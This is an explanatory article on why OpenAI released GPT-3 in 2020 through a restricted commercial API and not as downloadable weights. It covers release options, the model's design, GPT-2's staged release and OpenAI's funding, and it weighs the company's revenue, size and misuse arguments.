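# OpenAI's release of GPT-3 through a restricted commercial API

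## Ways to share a language model, and what GPT-3 was

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text. The American AI company OpenAI built it and described it in a paper in May 2020. In June OpenAI began to offer it to approved customers through an API (application programming interface), an online service that takes in text and returns the model's output while the model stays on the company's servers. In September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products and services.

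OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, to the public. Most of the argument over GPT-3 is about the difference between having a copy of the weights and connecting to a computer that has one.

### What the weights are, and what they allow

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), compared how likely the model was to continue openings such as "The detective was a" with a word for a man or a word for a woman. The male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The model learned this pattern from its training text, not from a rule written by OpenAI.

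The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. Tokens are fragments of text, and each can be a whole word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. API customers pay for both the tokens they send and the tokens they get back.

A model of this kind is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The developer's spending on training produces the final weights, and anyone who has them and a fairly short program to run them has the model.

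Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own machines, without sending patient notes or client files elsewhere. They can study what its parts do. They can also retrain it on further examples (called fine-tuning), perhaps for a language the developer neglected or for drafting legal documents. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judge that users can remove safeguards much more easily from a model they have downloaded than from one they reach through a company's servers. They add that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to do so, and that the concern is the determined few. Users can also keep a downloaded model permanently. A download site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but nobody else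 can delete the copies on users' own disks.

API customers can do none of this without the host's consent. They send and receive text. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as an extra, but the altered model stays on the host's machines, under the host's rules. The host can also watch how customers use the service, change the filters, close an account, or shut the whole system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these powers with the developer's position after a download, when people can copy and modify the model out of the developer's sight. The powers are useful against spammers, but they also affect honest customers, whose products work only as long as the host keeps running the model and is willing to serve them.

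### From no release to open source

Developers can share a language model in more than two ways. Solaiman (2023) sorted releases into six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. Five levels are enough to compare GPT-3's release with the alternatives that OpenAI's critics had in mind.

| Option | Who can use the model | Who can study it | Can the developer withdraw access? |
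|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | The same staff; outsiders have only what the developer publishes | Outsiders have no access to lose |
| Hosted API with approval | Applicants whom the developer accepts | Accepted applicants, by sending prompts and examining the output | Yes, from one customer or from all |
| Hosted API for anyone | Anyone who opens an account and pays any charge | Any account holder, again from the outside only | Yes |
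| Weights under a licence | Anyone who downloads them and has the hardware, within the licence's terms | The same people, down to the single weight, though often without the training data | No; the developer can go to court over a breach but cannot recall the copies |
| Full open source | Anyone with the hardware, for any purpose | Anyone, with the code and either the training data or information about it | No |

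At the closed end, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to show. Solaiman's examples are Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, and Imagen, Google's image generator. Published samples can make such systems look better than they are. A company might show generated animals but no human faces, so readers would learn little about the system's biases.

An API host that requires approval can refuse a bad use before it starts, while one with open sign-up mostly has to notice it afterwards. Customers can still get around approval by sharing passwords or screens. OpenAI's service of June 2020 required approval. Solaiman classes it as an API that allowed only queries, but OpenAI's launch announcement also advertised training on a customer's own examples, so that option may have reached few people at first. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, later used the term "structured access"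 for arrangements in which people use a system through controlled interactions without getting a copy of it.

Even a query-only API reveals some information about the model behind it. Solaiman reports that people worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API from the answers alone, using software that the research collective EleutherAI built for testing language models.

The largest step in the table is from the API to the download, because it cannot be reversed. A developer can open an API to more people and later restrict it, but cannot recall a published file. Some developers have tried to make this step less abrupt through staged release. OpenAI, for example, released its earlier model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Others have offered downloads only to selected researchers, which Solaiman considers a useful but unreliable barrier because researchers pass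 files to colleagues. Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Once weights are out, any checking of who uses them is left to the sites that distribute the model and the firms that build on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls these the main remaining levers.

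Downloadable weights are also useful to fewer people than it seems, because large models do not fit on ordinary computers and the file is of little use without suitable hardware. This matters for GPT-3 in particular, and OpenAI used it as an argument for the API.

Licences for downloadable weights vary considerably. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) separates permissive licences, which let people use, modify and sell a model if they keep the notice, from custom ones that add conditions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a permissive licence. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, asks firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, and Meta requires products based on Llama 4 to carry the words "Built with Llama". Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

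People disagree about what counts as an open-source language model. Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, reserves the term for weights released together with their training data and code, and calls weights alone "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, asks whether anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without permission. Its *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require the training data itself. The argument is that programmers need source code to change a program, but people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its training data. This is true of fine-tuning, but the argument is less convincing for someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does or to rebuild it from scratch. These distinctions were still unsettled in 2020, when people, including those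 at OpenAI, commonly used "open source" loosely to mean that the weights and some code were available to download.

### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is properly the name of the largest. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, nearly all of them weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Leaving aside "sparse" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters at each step, no earlier model had even a tenth as many parameters as GPT-3. In a common format that uses two bytes per number, GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes.

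OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered copy of the public web and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that other sites had linked to. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second. The researchers reported that a bug had left some questions from standard tests in the training text, but they did not retrain the model because they could not justify the cost. They instead estimated the effect on the scores and found it small for most tests.

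Brown and colleagues built such a large model to see whether it could do without fine-tuning. The usual practice in 2020 was to fine-tune a general model on thousands of labelled examples for each job, producing separate models for tasks such as translation and answering questions. Brown and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. They called this few-shot learning, with "one-shot" for a single example and "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, which left room for between 10 and 100 examples.

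One of their prompts concerned English grammar. The researchers wrote a single correction by hand, then gave GPT-3 one faulty sentence after another to put right. Without the labels and the intervening sentences, it comes down to this:

> I eated the purple berries → I ate the purple berries. The patient was died →

GPT-3 continued with "The patient died." The prompt contained no grammar rules and didn't identify grammar as the subject, but the corrected sentence was the most likely continuation of the pattern in the text. The method sometimes made mistakes. When asked to fix a clumsy sentence about someone renting a house cheap, GPT-3 dropped the word "cheap" and lost part of the meaning.

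If the two English sentences in the prompt are replaced with an English sentence and its French translation, the same weights will translate. This is why one service could cover so many uses. A customer who wanted a new function had to write a new prompt, but didn't need a specialised model or access to the weights. When OpenAI (2020) announced the API, it described a "text in, text out" interface that people could try on "virtually any English language task", and said that users could "program" it by showing it a few examples. If every use had still required a fine-tuned model, OpenAI would have had to train and store one for each customer or hand over the weights. Few-shot prompting let it keep the weights and still sell a service that customers could adapt to their own purposes.

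How well this worked depended on the task. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words after the researchers had inserted punctuation or spaces between the letters. It got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. On words spelled backwards, it scored under 1% however many examples it saw. In few-shot arithmetic, it added two-digit numbers without error, but got 80% of three-digit sums and about one in ten five-digit sums right. The researchers could not say how much the model was learning tasks from the prompt and how much it was recognising tasks it had seen in training.

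Much of GPT-3's ability came from its size. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, could add two-digit numbers only about half the time. But its size also made GPT-3 awkward to own. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages used around 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, a few cents' worth, yet described models on this scale as "expensive and inconvenient" to run. The expense came from the specialised hardware needed to hold the model, which favoured anyone who could use the same hardware to serve many customers.

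Few-shot prompting also gave the researchers their clearest reason for caution. They prompted GPT-3 with three news articles and the headline and subheading of a fourth, which it then wrote. They asked about 80 Americans to tell these articles, some 200 words each, from ones written by people. The readers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately poor model used as a control. Brown and colleagues called the result concerning and listed spam, phishing, disinformation and fraudulent essays among the possible uses. They had been watching forums where people trade advice on fraud, malware and disinformation, and had seen much discussion of language models after GPT-2 came out in 2019, but few experiments since and no successful use. In May 2020 they judged that the danger from such people was not immediate, but that a more reliable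 model could change that.

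## 2015 to April 2020: from a promise of open source to a need for revenue

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December, committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" gave the directors considerable discretion, and the certificate did not specify when open source would apply. The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator.

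Three days later OpenAI (2015) introduced itself to the public. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not use the phrase "open source". Fortune (2015) took these commitments as a reaction against research that companies publish but steer towards their own commercial interests. Altman went further in an interview at the launch, promising that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Within weeks Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, was more careful, telling an interviewer that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, though it would do so by default.

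### What the founders meant by "open"

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, many of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. They show that the founders had doubts about full openness from the start. In June 2015 Altman expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

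The emails also show that the founders worried about hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. By launch day, Altman had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. Two months later, Brockman wrote that the founding team's salaries were $275,000 and that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one member about $1.25 million a year. Although OpenAI could not match such sums, it could offer researchers the freedom to publish.

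On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published email, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system quickly advances far beyond human ability. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment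 purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk knew its mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The quotation in the post's main text ends just before the remark about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* drew its main lesson from that remark, concluding that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic.

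That is a little stronger than what Sutskever wrote. He gave recruitment as a reason for sharing everything at first, and safety as the reason for sharing less later. But the email is good evidence that, three weeks after the launch, at least two of the founders expected full openness to be temporary. It is weaker evidence that they would have thought GPT-3 was the right point to end it, because Sutskever was writing about a runaway superhuman system, which GPT-3 was not.

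The founders were also willing to say part of this publicly. When a Wired fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that doing so was the best approach "in the short term", but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording.

### Promises to the tax authorities, and the Charter

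OpenAI made a firmer promise to the US tax authorities in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes OpenAI as writing that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI also said that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies and that it would share its software under open-source licences. The passages quoted by the Associated Press contain no qualifier like "when applicable".

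Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the agency that the application looked typical. He said a charity's plans may change later, provided it reports the change on its annual tax returns, as OpenAI had done. So the application did not permanently bar OpenAI from going into business. It is still the clearest record of what OpenAI told a public authority it intended, and it came eight months after Sutskever's email.

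OpenAI's language had softened by August 2017, when it registered as a charity in California and wrote that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". This is a looser commitment than promising to release software.

The change became explicit in April 2018 in the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of the principles OpenAI meant to follow in pursuing its mission. OpenAI was then publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It would put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. OpenAI also anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources", but it did not say that this need might lead it to publish less in order to have something to sell.

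### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI first applied that passage of the Charter to a language model ten months later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to in posts other users approved of. It published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

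OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped that few groups would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss what such models meant before they became common. In May it adopted a schedule for the delayed release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | What OpenAI did at the same time |
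|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model, training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners, and published about 250,000 samples of text from each size of model |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release so far and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
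| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model's weights and a program for detecting its text |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised these figures. Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

At each step OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from a version, how soon others might publish an equivalent, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already released. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one, but that many other groups could already train something similar.

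Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. OpenAI reported in August that researchers at Cornell had shown people news articles written by GPT-2, and that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples to imitate how a propagandist would work. With the final release in November, OpenAI reported that Cornell's credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

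A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies. OpenAI's detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Genuine text is usually far more common than fake text, so even a small error rate can flag more genuine articles than fakes. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 articles, a detector that misjudged 5% of both kinds would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine articles. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It also acknowledged that publishing its detector would help people evade it.

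OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse, though it said it could not know of every threat. The delay was also becoming less useful as others built similar models. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers released models larger than GPT-2 between August and November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

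### Was the danger overstated?

Researchers disagreed from the beginning about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Some thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The charge of publicity had some basis, because OpenAI let selected news organisations try a demonstration of the model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Academics, who could not examine the model themselves, complained that OpenAI's warnings were overblown or disingenuous.

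Some arguments were less hostile. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching and research group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release because few people had yet done so thoughtfully. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, and agreed that judging such risks takes people from several fields. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth, in reply to critics who had pointed out that society coped with Photoshop.

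Later evidence supports the sceptics' view of how dangerous GPT-2 itself was. The absence of misuse during the nine months of staged release could have meant either that the model was harmless or that the caution had worked. But the full model was public from November 2019, and when OpenAI's researchers described GPT-3 in May 2020, they had still found no successful misuse. The delay was not necessarily a mistake. Researchers lost nine months with the largest model, but the delay produced new measurements of how credible the model's text was and how well it could be detected. Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the release, noted in 2023 that some specialists still recommended staged release, and that proper research on a model's social effects can take weeks to years.

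The argument resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI published a statement of its approach to safety. It described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and traced that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. On this account, OpenAI's staff in 2019 had been practising for that jump and had treated a modest system as if it were far more powerful. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan quotes him as saying that "none of it" rested on expecting a sudden jump. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which is the method the company now recommends as "iterative deployment". He also objected that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who urges caution, so that a company may keep releasing models until somebody has overwhelming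 evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage was defending his own work, since he was the first-named author of the May 2019 update. But the February 2019 announcement supports his account of the motive. In it, OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation, abuse on social media and phishing, which are harms an ordinary text generator could cause. It expected such concerns to "grow over time", and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage's critics may still be right that OpenAI was too cautious about spam.

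Staged release had one further drawback for OpenAI. Once the whole model was public, OpenAI could not charge for its use.

### The bill for computing

OpenAI's first backers had pledged $1 billion. Musk proposed that figure because he thought the $100 million Altman and Brockman had planned to raise would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Actual donations were far smaller. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put them at about $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020.

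In a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever told Musk that the obstacle to building AI was a lack of key ideas. He said that top people produced those ideas, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but less important. The founders later changed their minds. They worked out how much computing AGI might require and, by OpenAI's account, realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year.

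This also made openness less useful to OpenAI. While talented people were the scarcest resource, a promise to publish everything helped the company compete for them. But the promise did not bring in money for computers, and giving away results left OpenAI with less to sell.

Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record a need for up to $150 million in 2018. The founders thought they would eventually have to raise $10 billion. Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that number. The founders discussed a for-profit company under Musk, a merger with his car company Tesla and, in January 2018, the sale of a new digital currency. None of these happened, and Musk left the board that February.

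OpenAI selected these documents for its court fight with Musk, so they are not a neutral sample. But the two sides agreed on the cost. Musk wrote to OpenAI in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The jump in training costs from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also suggested that OpenAI needed much more money.

In March 2019, between the first and second stages of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so somebody who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. According to Wikipedia, the nonprofit was the only controlling shareholder. Most of its board members could not hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not take part in certain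 votes. OpenAI LP still needed to earn money, because investors could receive a return only if it eventually made a profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, meaning a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP in July 2019, more than seven times what the nonprofit received in donations over five years. In September 2016, Altman had already sent Musk draft terms for a deal with Microsoft, which would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million and get OpenAI's views on what to offer its cloud customers. After the 2019 investment, OpenAI moved its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

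When it announced the deal, OpenAI named Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising "pre-AGI" technologies, meaning whatever it built on the way to AGI. OpenAI said it needed a great deal of capital and would license some of its technology to cover its costs. It considered building a product the most obvious way to cover them, but rejected this because "that would mean changing our focus". Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy about what the company had promised Microsoft.

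Eleven months later OpenAI was offering a product of its own, the API. This did not entirely contradict its earlier statement, because OpenAI supplied a general tool and customers built the finished applications. OpenAI also licensed technology to Microsoft that September, as planned. But it now had to set prices, keep a service running and decide which customers to accept, which was the kind of change of focus it had said it wanted to avoid.

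### The certificate of April 2020

Two months before the launch, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation. An open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring, by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2025), dates the new version to 23 April 2020. OpenAI's court filing includes both the old and new wording. The corporation's specific purpose changed from funding research, development and distribution of AI technology, as written in 2015, to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The sentence about openness stayed similar, but OpenAI's promise to seek to open source technology became a promise to "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable".

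Even the loosest meaning of "open source" in 2020 required something people could download, whereas a company can distribute a technology like GPT-3 by selling access to it while keeping the weights. Under the old wording, someone could at least have asked why open source was not "applicable" to GPT-3, but the new wording left little to question if the service benefited the public.

Given the dates, OpenAI may have amended its certificate to clear the way for the API, but the timing is not proof. The new statement of purpose repeats the mission from the 2018 Charter almost word for word, so OpenAI may only have been belatedly updating the certificate to match what it was already saying in public. The old wording had never been a strict obligation either, as OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 while the 2015 certificate was still in force.

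Although OpenAI revised other documents, its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020), which covers the year of the API's launch, still described the nonprofit's goal as advancing digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

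## June 2020: the API launch and OpenAI's three reasons

OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020, about two weeks after it published the GPT-3 paper. People could apply to build the service into an existing product, develop a new application, or help explore the models' strengths and limits. The API ran several models from the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI had modified to answer faster and handle more requests at once. Many of OpenAI's own teams had already switched to the API so that they didn't have to run a large model across many machines themselves.

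The launch was a private beta, a trial open only to applicants whom OpenAI accepted. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the first two months would be free. OpenAI's announcement named four testers: the search company Algolia, the study-tool maker Quizlet, Reddit, and the Middlebury Institute, which had tested the year before whether GPT-2 could be used to produce extremist propaganda. VentureBeat also listed Koko, MessageBird, Sapling, the companion chatbot Replika and the legal technology company Casetext. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that Reddit was exploring whether the API could help moderate posts. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) reported that other early customers used it to improve search or to give feedback on answers to maths problems. In July OpenAI began "drip-feeding"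 GPT-3 to more applicants, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, and the examples they shared spread quickly on social media.

Altman and Brockman gave launch-day interviews for *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020). Altman borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money to make more movies, and said he did not think OpenAI could succeed in its mission "without doing things like this along the way". He hoped Microsoft's large sales staff would eventually help sell the API, though they were not yet doing so. Microsoft, Google and IBM already sold their own language services. Boris Evelson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought OpenAI's service would have to be better than its rivals' and easy enough for people without technical training to use.

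A year earlier, OpenAI had decided against building a product because doing so would change its focus. It now wrote that the API had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology".

### What OpenAI said in June and what it added later

OpenAI updated the questions and answers in its online announcement on 18 September 2020, so some of the wording dates from three months after the launch. A copy of the post from 31 July has an earlier version of the list. The three reasons for choosing an API are identical in both versions, and VentureBeat quoted or paraphrased all three on launch day, so they can safely be dated to June.

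OpenAI rewrote its answer about misuse. In July it said that it had individually vetted the testers and would end access for uses that caused physical or mental harm. By September it had added a mandatory review of each application before launch. It had also explained that it was selling GPT-3 after holding back GPT-2 because malicious use is "difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced". Journalists had noticed the contrast immediately. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described the API as a rentable version of something OpenAI had once considered too dangerous to release. This was imprecise, since the earlier warning concerned GPT-2, but GPT-3 was more capable, so it was fair to ask why OpenAI was releasing it.

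OpenAI's answer about bias also changed. In June it said that its models' biases would appear "on occasion" in the text they produced, but in September it wrote that the biases "will be reflected in generated text".

### Three arguments for an API

OpenAI's first reason was that selling access would help pay for its research and its work on safety and policy. The argument depends on three premises: that this work costs more than donors will give, that customers will pay for GPT-3, and that they would pay OpenAI less if the weights were public. Only the third bears on whether to release the weights, and OpenAI did not state it. If anyone could download GPT-3, a cloud company could host it and charge less than OpenAI, because the company would not have to recover the cost of the research. TechTalks' *The GPT-3 economy* (2020) called the decision "not much of a surprise" after OpenAI announced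 in 2019 that it would commercialise some of its technology.

The revenue argument would justify an API and closed weights even if GPT-3 had been small and harmless. It is a weaker argument against a research-only release, because OpenAI could have published the weights under a licence that banned commercial hosting and kept most of its paying customers. OpenAI would, however, have had to find and sue anyone who broke the terms. The argument also applies to every model that people will pay for, so it could justify keeping weights closed indefinitely. It doesn't explain why OpenAI vetted customers, since a company that only wanted revenue would accept everyone who could pay.

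The second reason OpenAI gave was that many of the models behind the API were very large, took a lot of expertise to develop and deploy, and were very expensive to run, so only larger companies could benefit from them directly. It hoped the API would make the models accessible to smaller businesses and organisations.

GPT-3's size is a good reason to offer a hosted service, regardless of OpenAI's need for money or fear of misuse. But it isn't a reason to withhold the weights. A small business that cannot run GPT-3 loses nothing when a university downloads it, and OpenAI could have published the weights while also selling access to the API.

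The third reason was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API. It could not predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time than to publish a model "where access cannot be adjusted" if the applications proved harmful. The argument depends on publication being irreversible. Suppose that publishing the weights has a probability p of causing H dollars of damage, and that waiting a year deprives the public of c dollars of benefits. If a year of watching API customers would reveal the harm in time to avoid it, waiting is worthwhile whenever p × H is greater than c. With a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, a year's delay would be worth up to $10 million in lost benefits.

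OpenAI gave no estimates of this kind, and its researchers had found no successful misuse of language models by May 2020. The argument also depends on OpenAI noticing abuse and acting on it, and on other developers not publishing an equally good model. If a rival published one a year later, keeping GPT-3's weights private could prevent at most a year of harm.

Where these conditions hold, the misuse argument justifies both an API and closed weights, regardless of OpenAI's finances. It would be even stronger for a model that ran on a laptop, because more people could misuse it. Unlike the revenue argument, it weakens with time, and it mostly disappears if years of use show that a model does little harm. OpenAI had accepted this with GPT-2 and published the full model after nine months. In its GPT-3 announcement, OpenAI mentioned broadening access but set no date or test for publishing the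 weights.

In answer to a separate question about why it was releasing a commercial product at all, OpenAI added that it wanted to see what problems arose when people used AI systems in the real world, to prepare for deploying more powerful ones. Altman similarly told Vanian that selling software would show how useful the technology was and that beating academic benchmarks "was never what we cared about". OpenAI could learn a lot from customers' requests, but it could have done so while others used the weights, so this too is mainly a reason for having an API.

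### How much hardware GPT-3 needed

The size argument can be checked with arithmetic. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes. To generate text quickly, a computer must hold the whole model in the fast memory of its graphics cards. Nvidia's V100, which many AI laboratories used in 2020, had up to 32 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would require at least eleven cards.

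Eleven cards would barely be enough to run the model, because the software also stores intermediate results for every token of the text it is processing. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 12,288 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, that is about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.7 gigabytes for a text of the maximum 2,048 tokens. Eleven cards hold 352 gigabytes, and the 2 gigabytes left after loading the model would be enough for only about 400 tokens. Twelve cards have room for three full-length texts at once, and sixteen cards, or two servers of eight, have room for about sixteen.

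No ordinary office had such a machine, and most small companies had nobody who could set one up, so OpenAI was right on this point. Sharing also cut costs significantly, because a customer who needed GPT-3 for ten minutes a day would otherwise have had to pay for sixteen cards that sat idle the rest of the time.

But a large university, a national computing centre or a medium-sized technology company could easily have afforded sixteen graphics cards. Training was the greater obstacle. VentureBeat cited an estimate that training GPT-3 had cost more than $12 million, but people who downloaded the weights would not have had to pay for that. Anyone without suitable hardware could have rented it by the hour from a cloud provider. A provider could also have loaded one copy of GPT-3 and sold access to thousands of small customers, as OpenAI did. Small businesses needed a host for the model, but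 it did not have to be OpenAI, and competition between hosts would probably have lowered the price.

The size argument was weaker still for the smaller members of the GPT-3 family. The second largest had 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes, so it would have fitted on one 32-gigabyte card. OpenAI kept the weights of these smaller models private as well, and their size cannot have been the reason.

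The question of who could have run GPT-3 also affects the misuse argument. If only large companies could have run it, few spammers could have, and publishing the weights would have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared. But if cloud hosts could have offered it to everybody, spammers could have used it too, since a single host with no rules would have been enough. So the cloud hosts are the best objection to OpenAI's point about size, but they also make its point about misuse more convincing.

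OpenAI later left the size argument out of at least one account of its decision. In a comment on open weights to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on such policy, OpenAI (2024) explained why it had released GPT-3 through an API. It quoted its 2020 statements about revenue and misuse but not the one between them about size. It may have been saving space, as it said only that it had "several motivations". But the two reasons it quoted are the ones that justify closed weights, which was what the agency had asked about.

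In the same comment, OpenAI said that both open weights and APIs were useful, and acknowledged the benefits of published weights for research, local use and modification. It noted that it had published the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, while continuing to offer its "flagship" models through APIs and products. This division fits the revenue argument well, because customers will pay most for the flagship models. It also fits the misuse argument, if the most capable models are the most dangerous.

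### What customers paid

The free trial lasted longer than the two months OpenAI had announced. In early September 2020, the independent writer Gwern Branwen posted a price plan that OpenAI had shown to its testers, and OpenAI confirmed to Tech Monitor (2020) that the plan would take effect on 1 October. The Next Web published the details, which are enough to calculate the price per 1,000 included tokens.

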